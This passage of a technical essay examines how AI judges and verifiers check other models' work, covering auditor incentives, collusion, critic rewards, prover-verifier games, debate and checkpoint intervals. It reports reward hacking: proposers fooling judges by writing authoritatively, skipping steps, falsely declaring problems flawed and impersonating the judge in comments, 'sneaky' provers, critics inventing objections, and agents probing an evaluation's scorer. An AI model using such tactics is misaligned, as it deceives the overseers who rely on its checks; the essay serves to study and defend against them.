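*Stepwise Think-Critique* (2025) found that a model was strongly biased towards approving its own mathematical work. After training on worked examples alone, the model marked only 4% of its answers wrong when 27% were. After reinforcement learning that rewarded accurate critiques, it marked 21% wrong when 29% were. *FABSVer* (2026), which trained a model to solve problems and check its solutions in one response, describes an early "free-riding" stage before the model learned to check. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) reports that unbalanced training data can make judges that score each step of an argument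 more likely to credit plausible but wrong steps.

A month without incidents could mean that the proposals were good or that nobody noticed the bad ones the judge missed. An operator may still take it as a reason to save money with a cheaper judge or less reasoning per verdict.

### The Gujarat auditors

A field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat tested the effect of changing auditors' incentives. The state requires many polluting factories to submit a yearly environmental audit, and each factory hired and paid its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, found that factories paid about 24,000 rupees per audit on average. They estimated that a full audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000, so many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

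Duflo and colleagues worked with the state regulator and randomly placed about half of 473 factories under new rules for two years:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor 45,000 rupees, whatever the report said.
- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings. These visits were called back-checks.
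- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The least accurate quarter of auditors received 35,000 rupees per audit and the most accurate half received 52,500.

Under the old rules, 29% of readings falsely showed a factory within the legal limit. For airborne particles, auditors reported that 7% of readings were over the limit, but back-checks found that 59% were. The new rules made false reports of compliance about 80% less likely. Audit firms that worked under both sets of rules at the same time reported more pollution at the factories under the new rules. This suggests that the rules changed how auditors behaved, rather than attracting more honest auditors.

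The factories also polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, mostly because the dirtiest plants cut their emissions. The share of readings within the limit barely changed, perhaps because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for large breaches.

The experiment tested the four changes together, so it can't show how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy pay began, which suggests the pay had an effect of its own, although Duflo and colleagues did not randomise that change separately. They argue that the changes depend on one another. Back-checks, for example, would give auditors little incentive to report accurately if a reputation for leniency still helped them win business.

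The auditors wanted money and future contracts, so the trial is better evidence about the people who choose AI judges than about the judges. A product team that wants fewer interruptions has a reason to prefer a lenient judge. The company could have another team choose the judge, and assess that team by having outsiders re-examine a random sample of the judge's verdicts.

### When proposer and judge gain together

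Fixed pay keeps a supervisor honest only if nobody can bribe the supervisor. Tirole (1985), in *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies*, analyses a firm that hires a supervisor to inspect a worker's output because the firm can't observe the quality itself. Suppose, with invented amounts, that the supervisor earns a fixed wage and the worker earns a £100 bonus if the supervisor reports no faulty pieces. The supervisor has no reason to lie unless the worker offers a bribe, say £40 to report a faulty batch as sound. Both then gain, since the worker still keeps £60 of the bonus, but the firm learns nothing from the report and would do better without a supervisor. Tirole notes that the supervisor becomes useful again if the firm can observe some outcome related to the true quality. Suppose customers return half of all faulty batches, and the supervisor loses £250 whenever an approved batch comes back.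 Approving a faulty batch then costs the supervisor £125 on average, which is more than the worker could offer from the bonus.

If developers reward both the agent and the judge when a task finishes, the judge benefits from approving steps that help the agent finish, even if the agent offers it nothing in return. Developers can avoid this by basing the judge's reward on outcomes that neither model controls, such as a later test failure or a user's objection.

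### Rewarding only catches, or only agreement

The reward also has to balance misses against false blocks. Suppose a judge earns *G* for rejecting a bad proposal, loses *F* for rejecting a good one and gets nothing for accepting. If the probability that a proposal is bad is *p*, rejecting it earns *p* × *G* − (1 − *p*) × *F* on average. The reward therefore favours rejection whenever

*p* > *F* / (*F* + *G*)

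The threshold is 50% if *F* and *G* are equal, and 10% if *G* is nine times *F*. If false blocks carry no penalty, the threshold is zero, and the judge does best by rejecting anything that might be wrong. If it also has to name a fault, this reward encourages it to invent one.

Rewarding a judge only for agreeing with users discourages honest verdicts. Claude Code users approve the great majority of permission prompts, so a judge rewarded only for matching their decisions would score well by approving every prompt.

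Developers can make a judge stricter or more lenient by changing how much they reward it for recognising right answers relative to wrong ones. In *Towards Better RL Training Data Utilization via Second-Order Rollout* (2026), this adjustment raised either a small model's precision or its recall on mathematics problems, always at the expense of the other. Without a correction, leniency may be the more common problem. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), critics gave unwarranted endorsements in 7% to 20% of cases and invented objections in 0.8% to 10.7%.

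*ReCrit* (2026) bases the reward on whether an answer was right before and after a round of criticism. Correcting a wrong answer earns the largest reward, and keeping a right one earns a smaller reward. Making a right answer wrong brings the largest penalty. The penalty is small when a wrong answer stays wrong, because a large one could teach the model to change answers blindly.

### CriticGPT's inserted bugs

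McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) used planted errors to train a judge in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*. The judge, CriticGPT, was a version of GPT-4 that commented on code from ChatGPT. OpenAI paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into the code and describe each one as if they had found it in a review. The contractors tested each bug on an existing critic, aiming for bugs that it missed at least once in three attempts. They then rated several critiques of the altered code. OpenAI trained a separate model to predict these ratings and used its predictions as CriticGPT's reward.

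The inserted bugs gave the contractors something definite to look for. Without a known bug, a contractor may be unable to judge an obscure criticism or notice an error that every critique missed. Contractors agreed with each other more often when they had a description of a known bug. In automated tests, critics trained without code with inserted bugs did much worse.

CriticGPT caught more of the inserted bugs than contractors did, although the contractors typically spent about 50 minutes on each review. On errors that ChatGPT had made naturally, raters preferred the models' critiques to human ones 63% of the time. But the models also invented more bugs than people did. Contractors who worked with CriticGPT caught about as many bugs as the model alone and invented fewer.

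McAleese and colleagues could adjust this balance after training. They generated many critiques of the same code, scored each by its predicted rating plus a bonus for every passage it criticised, and picked the one with the highest score. A larger bonus made the chosen critiques more complete but also added spurious complaints. They did not know what size of bonus would be best for training other models.

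CriticGPT is now mainly of historical interest, because it reviewed short pieces of code rather than whole projects. McAleese and colleagues also warn that inserted bugs differ from the ones that models make. When they trained other models to detect altered code, small models struggled but larger ones did better. A strong judge might therefore learn to recognise tampering instead of the kinds of mistake found in real work.

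### Checking the judge's reasons

*DeepSeekMath-V2* describes how to reward a judge when nobody has planted the fault. Its developers, at the Chinese company DeepSeek, collected 17,503 competition problems and had a model write proofs for them. Mathematicians graded a sample of the proofs as 1 for complete and rigorous, 0.5 for minor errors or 0 for fatal ones. The judge had to list any faults and give a grade. At first, its reward was

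format × (1 − |judge's grade − expert's grade|)

The format term is 1 if the response has the required parts and 0 otherwise. Under this reward, a judge could earn full marks for giving a flawed proof the right grade even if the fault it cited did not exist.

The developers therefore had experts rate the judge's explanations as well. They used these ratings to train a second judge, the meta-verifier, which checks whether the reported faults are real and justify the grade. The new reward was

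format × accuracy of the grade × quality of the explanation

Suppose experts give a proof 0.5, and a judge gives the same grade but justifies it with an invented fault. Under the old rule, the judge's reward was 1. The new rule multiplies the reward for an accurate grade by the meta-verifier's score for the explanation, so the judge gets 0 if the meta-verifier rejects the explanation.

The average quality score of the judge's explanations rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its grades remained as accurate as before. However, the meta-verifier assigned those scores, and the developers had trained the judge to earn high scores from it, so independent experts might have found a smaller improvement.

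DeepSeek used a similar reward to make the proof-writer honest about its own work. The proof's grade counted for 76% of the reward and the model's assessment of its proof for 24%. A worthless proof could still earn 0.24 if the model described its faults accurately, but nothing if the model claimed the proof was perfect. The final system scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition in which the best human score was 90. It also used extensive search, with up to 64 checks of each candidate proof, so the score doesn't show how much the reward contributed.

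*AdvancedMathBench* describes a 2026 judge trained in a similar way, with a meta-verifier that rewards agreement with the experts' findings. The system runs the judge eight times and accepts a proof only if every run accepts it. It scored 82.1 on a measure that combines precision and recall, well above GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting. Requiring eight acceptances lets fewer flawed proofs through but rejects more good ones. If each run independently rejected 5% of good proofs, the system would reject about a third of them.

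### Who judges the judge

A meta-verifier is also a model, so it may need its own judge, and that judge may need another. But each extra level can be easier than the one before. A judge may have to examine every line of a proof to find a fault, whereas a meta-verifier can start from the fault the judge reported.

DeepSeek used this difference to label new proofs automatically. It ran the judge several times on each proof and had the meta-verifier check every reported fault. If the meta-verifier confirmed enough of the lowest-scoring analyses, the proof received that score. If it confirmed no faults, the proof received full marks. The developers discarded unclear cases or sent them to experts. This process replaced human labelling in the last two rounds of training, and the developers say its labels agreed well with experts' judgments. But if every run missed the same fault, the process would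 label a bad proof as perfect and train the next judge to accept it.

The chain therefore has to end in something other than another model's opinion. One option is to use cases with known answers. For example, a contractor had inserted the bug in CriticGPT's test code, so no judge was needed to establish that it was there. Expert grades on a random sample serve the same purpose, provided the experts can recognise the right answer.

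Formal checks can also end the chain. Truebit reduces a dispute to one step that a trusted network can compute, and Lean can confirm each step of a formal proof. *LeanPRM* (2026) uses Lean to help supervise judges of proofs written in ordinary language. A proof checker works without incentives, but it can't determine whether a user consented to a deletion.

That kind of question needs a human audit, preferably by someone who gains nothing from a favourable result. In Gujarat, the colleges that did the back-checks could not audit the same factories, so they were not competing for that business. McAleese and colleagues found that contractors usually rated their own critiques more generously than independent raters did, which is a good reason not to let the people who maintain a judge audit it.

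Human auditors make mistakes too. McAleese and colleagues ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT answers that a first rater had called "flawless". When CriticGPT reported a problem, a person reviewed the answer with the critique, and in 24% of cases found a fault that substantially lowered the rating. In a separate test without critiques, second raters gave similarly low marks to only 6% of "flawless" answers. CriticGPT had selected the answers in the first group, so the comparison exaggerates how much its critiques helped the reviewers. Still, a critic can point auditors to errors they would otherwise miss. When people audit the critic itself, they should judge at least part of the sample without its help, or they may repeat its mistakes.

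## Training a proposer against a judge

When a judge's verdicts are the proposer's training reward, the proposer learns to produce whatever the judge accepts, whether or not it is correct. Many tasks have no answer key, so developers may have no other reward to use.

### How training concentrates on the judge's mistakes

Suppose a judge accepts every right answer and 5% of wrong ones. The proposer gives 1,000 answers to a set of hard problems, and only 10 are right. The judge accepts those 10 and about 50 of the 990 wrong ones. As a gate, the judge stops about 940 wrong answers, but using its verdicts as a reward trains the proposer to give the roughly 60 accepted answers more often, and about 50 of those are wrong.

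If the proposer learned to give only answers like these 60, in the same proportions, the judge would accept all of them, and five sixths would be wrong. The judge's miss rate would rise from 5% on the untrained proposer's wrong answers to 100% on the trained proposer's, even though the judge itself had not changed.

Accuracy still rises in this example, from 1% to about 17%. In other cases it can fall, because a trick that works on hard problems may also work on easier ones. Suppose the judge accepts any answer that declares the problem flawed. On problems the proposer can solve 70% of the time, an honest attempt earns an average reward of 0.7, while declaring the problem flawed earns 1. The proposer therefore learns to use the trick, and accuracy drops while the reward goes up.

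Researchers call this over-optimisation, and they call exploiting a flawed reward "reward hacking". According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), the score usually keeps improving while real quality levels off and then declines. The survey cites Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023), who found that the gap between the score and real quality grows predictably with the amount of optimisation.

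### Current measurements

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) measured over-optimisation in a recent model. In RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a model's verdicts supply the reward. The researchers trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics problems. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which did not change during training. They used an answer key only to measure accuracy.

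The reward rose throughout training, but accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then declined, and the judge became worse at telling right solutions from wrong ones. The proposer had learned to write in an authoritative tone, skip steps and declare problems flawed. It also inserted comments that impersonated the judge, and these appeared in about 90% of its solutions by 30% of the way through training. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

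The same thing can happen when nobody retrains the model. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes an optimiser that repeatedly changed an agent to raise its scores from a judge. Nothing in the record of changes pointed the optimiser to the judge's bias towards certain keywords, but it still found that copying the judge's vocabulary raised scores more easily than doing more precise work. On 47 contract-analysis cases, exploiting the evaluation gave a pass rate of 100%, against 68.1% for a clean baseline. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) cautions that these are failures observed in one project, not a controlled comparison.

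An agent that can act on its surroundings may also investigate the scorer directly. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the OpenAI agents that attacked the model-hosting company Hugging Face in July 2026 seemed driven mainly by wanting to understand how an evaluation's scorer worked.

### Prover–verifier games

Training a judge against a proposer that tries to fool it can make the judge harder to fool. *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) sets this up as a game between a powerful, untrusted "prover" (the proposer) and a weaker, trusted "verifier" (the judge). The judge earns reward for answering a yes-or-no question correctly, while the prover earns reward for getting the judge to answer "yes", whatever the correct answer is.

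In one task, the judge had to decide whether an image contained a blue plus sign. The prover learned to send the coordinates of the plus, and the judge learned to look there. When there was no plus, the prover sent the coordinates of the most convincing patch it could find, and the judge rejected it. So the judge could use the prover's help without trusting it. Judges trained with fully cooperative provers were easy to deceive.

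The order in which the players choose their strategies also matters. If the prover commits first, the judge can adapt to any pattern in its messages, so the prover does best by sending messages that carry no information, a failure that Anil and colleagues call "flood-the-zone". If the judge sees the question before it commits, in their theory it can adopt the right answer and ignore the prover. They proved that the game has the desired solution when the judge commits first, before it sees the question. The prover then has to produce evidence that meets a fixed standard.

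Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, adapted the idea to written solutions of grade-school mathematics problems. Both players were GPT-4-type models, but developers had used about a thousand times as much computation to train the prover as the judge. A prompt told the prover whether to be helpful or "sneaky". Training went as follows:

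1. The prover writes many solutions, some of them wrong. The judge learns to score the right ones above the wrong ones, using the answer key.
2. The prover trains in both roles. The helpful role rewards right solutions that the judge scores highly, and the sneaky role rewards wrong solutions that the judge scores highly.
3. The researchers add the new solutions to the judge's training examples and train it again from its original state. The tricks that worked in the last round are now among the examples it learns to reject.
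4. The prover also returns to its original state and trains against the new judge. The rounds continue until the sneaky prover can no longer find convincing wrong solutions.

The reward compares each solution's score with the average for other solutions to the same problem. For a solution that scores 0.8 above average, it is:

| Prover's role | Right solution | Wrong solution |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful | +0.8 | −0.8 |
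| Sneaky | −0.8 | +0.8 |

A solution that scores below average gets −1 in either role, so both roles have to learn to convince the judge. Kirchner and colleagues also tried a reward that put correctness first and gave a fixed penalty for any solution that did not fit its role, but it worked less well. They suspect that the two roles quickly developed different styles, so the judge could tell them apart without learning to check the mathematics.

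### What legibility costs

Kirchner and colleagues wanted solutions that people could also check, a property they call legibility. They gave contractors 45 seconds to decide whether each solution was correct. When the researchers trained the prover only to get right answers, its solutions grew longer and eventually became largely unintelligible. OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) reports that contractors made nearly twice as many errors on these solutions as on less optimised ones.

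After training with the prover-verifier game, contractors judged the helpful prover's solutions as accurately as they had judged the starting model's. But the prover gained only about half as much accuracy as a model trained for right answers alone, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call a "legibility tax". Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put the final accuracies at 60% for the prover and 80% for the model trained for right answers alone.

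The judge also became harder to fool. In later rounds, new sneaky provers trained separately to attack it generally needed more training to find a weakness. A judge with a hundredth of the prover's training computation withstood every such attack after the initial round, though each attack was limited to 8,000 training steps. A judge with a thousandth remained vulnerable to some attacks until round four, and one with a ten-thousandth made training unstable. A judge as large as the prover did not become more robust, possibly because the sneaky prover could predict its mistakes too easily.

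Kim and Lee avoided most of the loss in accuracy by splitting the prover's job between two models. The solver is trained only to get right answers. The translator rewrites the solution so that a small judge can check it, while keeping the solver's answer. On grade-school problems, the solver scored 57.0% and the translated solutions 56.9%, compared with 22.3% for a prover trained in the ordinary game. Kim and Lee used small, older models and did not test whether people found the translations easier to check. They also acknowledge that their ordinary prover had no room to reason before writing its proof, which may explain part of its low score.

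Both versions of the game need an answer key because the rewards depend on which solutions are right. Training on questions with a key could still help with questions that have none, if the model keeps writing checkable solutions. Kirchner and colleagues hoped it would but did not test this.

### Debate

Debate helps the judge by giving the proposer an opponent, rather than by training the judge on the proposer's past tricks. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed that two AI systems with opposed rewards argue before a judge weaker than either. If one system makes a false claim, the other gains by exposing it. The judge may then have to settle only one disputed point rather than the whole question.

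Irving and colleagues used the theory of computation to argue that, if both debaters play perfectly, a judge limited to quick calculations could settle any question that a computer can answer with a reasonable amount of memory, even if the computer would take impractically long. They tested debate only on images of handwritten digits and said that experiments with language and human judges were still needed.

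Most later experiments compare debate with "consultancy", in which one adviser argues for one answer and nobody replies. In an early test, short written debates between people about the meaning of a story did not significantly improve judges' accuracy. Debate did better when the debaters could quote from a text the judge could not see. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, had two models argue for different answers over several rounds and found gains in this setting. But those gains may come partly from the quotations, since a debate gives the judge evidence from both sides.

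The results are mixed when judges can see everything the debaters see. Kenton, Siegel and others reported in 2024 that debate's advantage over consultancy was smaller in tasks of this kind, which covered mathematics, coding and logic. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* explains some of the variation. Its judges saw the full problem and a stronger model's answer. In consultancy, the proposer defended its answer alone. In debate, a critic could agree or disagree with the answer, so neither side had to defend a view it thought wrong. The score gave equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers.

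| Debaters | Judge | Task | Debate's advantage over consultancy, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Visual logic puzzles | 15.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Visual logic puzzles | 14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 14.0 (7.3 with a simpler prompt) |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | 1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 |

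The last two differences are small enough to be chance. In the three successful pairs, the critic was clearly better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and judges did less of their own checking after seeing the critic's output, tending to take its objection on trust. With only five pairs, this explanation is still a hypothesis, but a builder can measure both the critic's advantage and how much the judge checks before adding a critic.

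Where debate helped, judges accepted wrong answers 7.3 to 10 percentage points less often and rejected right answers about as often as before. This suits training, where accepting a wrong answer usually does more harm than rejecting a right one. Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's opening statement. Further rounds made no measurable difference, so a builder who wants only a more accurate verdict can probably leave them out.

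People may use debates differently from weaker AI models. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports this contrast. Each participant in its human experiment judged only one debate, so lessons from one debate could not affect a verdict on another. The result conflicts with the three successful pairs above, and the difference may depend on the models and tasks. Evidence that debates help a human judge is therefore only weak evidence that a small model can replace that judge.

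### Arguments too large to check

A skilled, honest debater can lose if the error is too hard to find. Suppose a dishonest debater claims that a very large number is prime when it is the product of two large primes. A fast test can show that the number is not prime without revealing its factors. The dishonest debater divides the possible factors into 100 ranges and claims, for each range, that it contains no factor. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false but can't tell which without factoring the number. If it has to pick one claim to dispute, it will probably pick a true one and lose.

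This is called the obfuscated-arguments problem. The dishonest debater can produce such arguments easily because it doesn't need to locate the error. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, had dealt with a related difficulty, which was that the original theory could require the honest side to do an impossibly long calculation. They designed debates in which the honest side's calculation is always manageable, even against a dishonest side with far more computation. But that does not help an honest debater that has to find the false claim among the 100.

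*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) changes the second debater's task. The first debater, the prover, still divides the question into smaller claims, but the second, the estimator, gives a probability for each claim instead of choosing one to attack. In the example, it could give each claim a 99% chance of being true. The prover can challenge an estimate, but it can't tell which range contains a factor either, so it has no good way to show that a particular estimate is wrong. A hundred claims that are each 99% likely don't establish that all of them are true, so the argument fails without anyone finding the factor.

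The guarantee assumes stability, meaning that small errors in the estimates don't change the final answer. An honest prover therefore has to avoid arguments that fail if one of many parts is slightly doubtful. Some true conclusions may have no stable argument, and the theory doesn't show how often that happens with real questions.

### Training with a critic

Kenton and colleagues tested whether a critic protects the judge during training, when the proposer has many chances to find the judge's weaknesses. In their debate version, one model played both proposer and critic. It wrote a solution in the first role and an objection in the second, and the two roles split the reward in proportion to how many of the judge's eight votes each received.

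With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7%, about two percentage points higher than without one. When Kenton and colleagues used the answer key as the reward, accuracy reached 77.3%, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap. More importantly, accuracy with the critic stayed near its peak as training continued. Without an answer key, a developer can't see when accuracy peaks, so they can't know when to stop training.

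Because the critic was rewarded for winning, it also learned to concede only rarely, even when instructed to confirm correct solutions. In early trials without a word limit, critiques grew long and the critic won almost every time, since the judge favoured longer text. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but left less room to explain subtle errors. Kenton and colleagues think a critic will exploit the judge unless the rules restrict it. In another 2026 experiment, by Wells and others, accuracy rose while the critic increasingly persuaded the judge with spurious objections.

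When Kenton and colleagues deliberately weakened the judge, a reply from the proposer helped the judge keep telling right solutions from wrong ones. With the standard judge, a reply showed no benefit in early trials. Debate training took more steps than ordinary training, and all of it was on mathematics with definite answers. On a question of taste or values, the judge might have no firm basis for settling a dispute.

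### Why the training judge should not be the deployed reviewer

Trębacz and colleagues argue that the judge that trains a coding model should not be the one that reviews code for its users. The training judge can be over-sensitive because nobody has to read its false alarms, and accepting a faulty solution, which teaches the model the fault, does more harm than withholding the reward from a correct one. It can also use extra information about the task and doesn't have to infer what a developer wanted.

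In deployment, a person has to read every comment. OpenAI values a reviewer's finding as

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose a correct finding saves 30 minutes, checking any finding takes 5 minutes, and a false alarm wastes another 10. A finding with a 60% chance of being correct is worth 18 − 5 − 4, or 9 minutes, while one with a 20% chance is worth −7 minutes. In this example, the reviewer should report only findings with at least a 37.5% chance of being correct. A training judge with the same threshold would ignore many faults that the model could have learned to avoid.

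Using one judge both to train the coding model and to review code for users could make it worse at both. If developers make the judge precise enough for users, it misses more faults, and training rewards the faulty code. Making it sensitive enough for training produces more false alarms, so users start to ignore it. The coding model may also learn to score well by writing overly cautious or stylised code, which is harder to review later. Trębacz and colleagues present this as a lesson from practice and do not report an experiment with a shared judge.

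Another reason to use different judges in training and deployment is that a proposer trained against a judge has had thousands of chances to learn which faults that judge overlooks. If the same judge then guards the deployed system, it could catch a far smaller share of the remaining faults than it did in tests before training. OpenAI's instructions to favour precision would not solve this, because the reviewer also has to miss different errors from the training judge.

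OpenAI also aims to keep automated graders from seeing the chain of thought during reinforcement learning. If a grader rewarded reasoning that looked good, the model could learn to hide bad intentions while still acting on them, and a monitor would lose the evidence it needs. OpenAI found that graders had accidentally scored chains of thought in some training of recent models. In Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, the reviewer mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis of the consequences.

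### Comparing the remedies

The evidence for the most obvious remedy, rewriting the judge's instructions, is poor. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, four rounds of stricter definitions, caps on scores and added checks failed to fix a judge of code quality. Making the judge write its reasons before its score did improve its agreement with reference labels. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* notes that this was a single campaign and that a model had supplied 39 of the 54 labels. Two other changes failed in Kenton and colleagues' experiments. Asking the judge to compare two solutions led to faster reward hacking, and making the proposer number its steps lowered peak accuracy.

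A held-out judge scores the proposer but never supplies its reward. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) trained models against one of two smaller judges, then graded them with GPT-OSS-120B, which it used only for evaluation. If the training judge's scores rise and the held-out judge's do not, over-optimisation is a likely cause. A held-out judge can detect this problem but not prevent it, and it misses errors that it shares with the training judge. Some errors may be shared in this study, because one of the training judges, GPT-OSS-20B, came from the same developer as the held-out judge. If a developer repeatedly chooses the version that scores best with the held-out judge, the choice will gradually favour that judge's mistakes too.

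Developers can retrain the judge on the tricks the proposer has found. Kirchner and colleagues tested this without assigning helpful and sneaky roles. They rewarded the proposer only for convincing the judge and let the proposer's accuracy fall below 20%. They then added its solutions to the judge's training data before the next round. The proposer generally took longer to exploit each new judge, and mid-sized judges improved most. Resistance to other kinds of attack improved only sometimes, and a pilot study found no clear gain in how well people could check the solutions. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* also reports that retraining a judge on new human feedback slows over-optimisation, but by less each time.

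When Kenton and colleagues averaged eight votes from the same judge model, the proposer still learned to fool it. Using different judges should help more. In the opening example, about 50 wrong answers and 10 right ones got past one judge. If a second judge also missed 5% of wrong answers, independently of the first, only two or three wrong answers would get past both. If the two judges' errors had a correlation of 0.39, as in the nine-judge panel, about 21 wrong answers would get past both, and most of the rewarded answers would still be wrong. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* notes that researchers have recommended using several judges for debate but have done little to test this.

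**Ground-truth samples.** Rewarding answers against an answer key gave the highest accuracy in Kenton and colleagues' experiments, but the tasks that most need a model as judge have no key. Experts can still mark a random sample of answers during training. If they mark 400 answers at each of two stages of training, a fall in accuracy from 75% to 65% would usually stand out from chance. Reliably detecting a fall of two percentage points would take several thousand answers at each stage.

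Of these remedies, only the expert sample measures accuracy without relying on another model, so it is the best basis for deciding when to stop training. A developer with a larger budget could also send experts the answers on which the training judge and the held-out judge disagree. Those answers are a good source of new tricks for training the next judge, but the developer should leave them out of the accuracy estimate because they are not a random sample.

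## Deciding where in a task to check

A long task gives an agent many chances to go wrong. Suppose a task has 100 steps and the agent gets each one right 99% of the time. The chance that all 100 are right is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. If a judge checks every step and catches 90% of the errors, and the agent repairs each one, only 0.1% of steps stay wrong. The task then succeeds about 90% of the time.

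Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*, tested whether GPT-6 Astra's error rate per step predicts how often it gets a whole chain of steps right. In each step, the model multiplied a number by a constant, added another constant and kept the last 16 digits. It got about 4.9% of steps wrong, so a 16-step chain should succeed 45% of the time. Of 100 such chains, 51 succeeded, and chance could explain the difference.

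The 90% figure depends on three assumptions.

The first assumption is that errors are independent. If half of all tasks have no errors and the other half have a 2% error rate per step, the average error rate is still 1% per step, but 57% of tasks succeed without any checking. Zhao, Guo and colleagues found that error rates varied sharply from one point in a chain to another. It matters more whether the judge fails on the same steps as the proposer. The related judge in the earlier example of easy and hard steps caught only 57.5% of the proposer's errors, which would make the success rate 65% instead of 90%.

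The second is that repairs work. If the agent fixes only half of the errors the judge catches, the success rate falls to 58%.

The third assumption is that the judge never blocks a good step. At the 0.4% false-block rate that Anthropic measured for auto mode, about a third of 100-step tasks would have at least one false block. If each of these ended the task, the success rate would drop from 90% to about 61%. Anthropic avoids most of this loss by letting the agent continue after a false block, so the agent usually has to retry only once.

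### How often to check work that can be redone

Checking every step is wasteful if the agent can redo its work with little effort. Let *v* be the work one check takes, measured in steps, and *e* the probability that a step fails. The judge checks after every *k* steps, and if it finds an error, the agent goes back to the previous check and redoes all *k* steps.

The check adds *v*/*k* to the cost of each step. A block fails with a probability of about *ek*, and redoing it takes *k* steps, which adds another *ek* per step. The overhead per step is therefore about

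*v*/*k* + *ek*

Longer blocks reduce the first term and increase the second. The total is lowest when the two are equal, which happens at

*k* = √(*v*/*e*)

If a check takes half as much work as a step and 1% of steps fail, it is best to check about every seven steps. Zhao, Guo and colleagues give an exact formula that also counts blocks of steps that fail more than once. The table compares the two.

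| Steps between checks | Approximate overhead | Exact overhead |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 52% |
| 5 | 15% | 16% |
| 7 | 14% | 15% |
| 10 | 15% | 16% |
| 20 | 23% | 25% |
| 100 | 101% | 175% |

Any interval from five to ten steps costs nearly the same, so rough estimates of *v* and *e* are good enough. The best interval also grows slowly as the agent improves, doubling when the agent makes a quarter as many errors. Anthropic's move from evaluating each sprint to evaluating the finished application fits this pattern.

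Zhao, Guo and colleagues also tested the formula on the 16-step chains. They counted each check as 1, 4 or 16 model calls and predicted that, of the intervals they tried, checking every 4, 8 and 16 steps respectively would use the fewest calls in total. The measurements agreed in all three cases. However, the judge in this test was a program that never made a mistake.

If a model acts as judge and catches 90% of the blocks with an error, about one 100-step task in ten will still contain one, whether the judge checks after every step or after every seven. This assumes the judge spots one mistake among seven steps as reliably as it spots a mistake in a single step, which a builder would need to test.

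The formula also assumes that a check takes the same amount of work however long the block is. This is roughly true of running a test suite, but a model that has to read every step does more work on a longer block. If the work is entirely proportional to the length of the block, waiting saves nothing, and the best interval is one step. One step is also the best interval for checks that take almost no work, such as those Afoud and Wu wrote in ordinary code.

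### The formula for computer checkpoints

Computer engineers have a similar formula for deciding how often a long computation should save its state. John Young published it in 1974, and Saxena, Hukerikar and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Checkpoint Interval with Availability as an Objective Function*, give a simplified derivation. The best interval is

√(2 × average time between failures × time to save)

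In the example above, with *v* as the cost of a save, this would give 10 steps instead of 7. The factor of 2 is there because a crash stops the computer immediately. *On the Combination of Silent Error Detection and Checkpointing* (Aupy, Benoit and colleagues, 2013) explains that a crash comes halfway through an interval on average, so the computer loses only half the interval's work. An agent that misreads a file usually carries on, and nobody notices until the next check, so the whole block is lost. Engineers call such mistakes silent errors.

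Silent errors can also spoil the saved copies. Aupy and colleagues modelled a ten-day computation on a machine that makes an error about every nine hours and keeps only its last three saves. Detecting an error takes about 18 minutes on average. When each save took ten minutes, the most efficient interval between saves was about 100 minutes, and the risk of ending up with no good save was about 1 in 2,600. Making saves ten times faster brought the most efficient interval below 35 minutes, but the risk rose to 1 in 2 because the machine could now overwrite all its good saves before detecting the error.

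They recommend checking the work immediately before a save, so that at least one save is always good. When saving takes much less work than checking, it can also help to save several times between checks. After a failed check, the computer goes back through the saves until it finds a good one. Saving often suits coding agents, since version control keeps older saves and makes each new one take almost no work.

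### Before an action that cannot be undone

The interval formula counts the loss from a failed block as the *k* steps needed to redo it. But if the third step of a seven-step block emails a customer list to the wrong person, the judge can't detect the error until four steps later, and repeating the block doesn't undo the disclosure.

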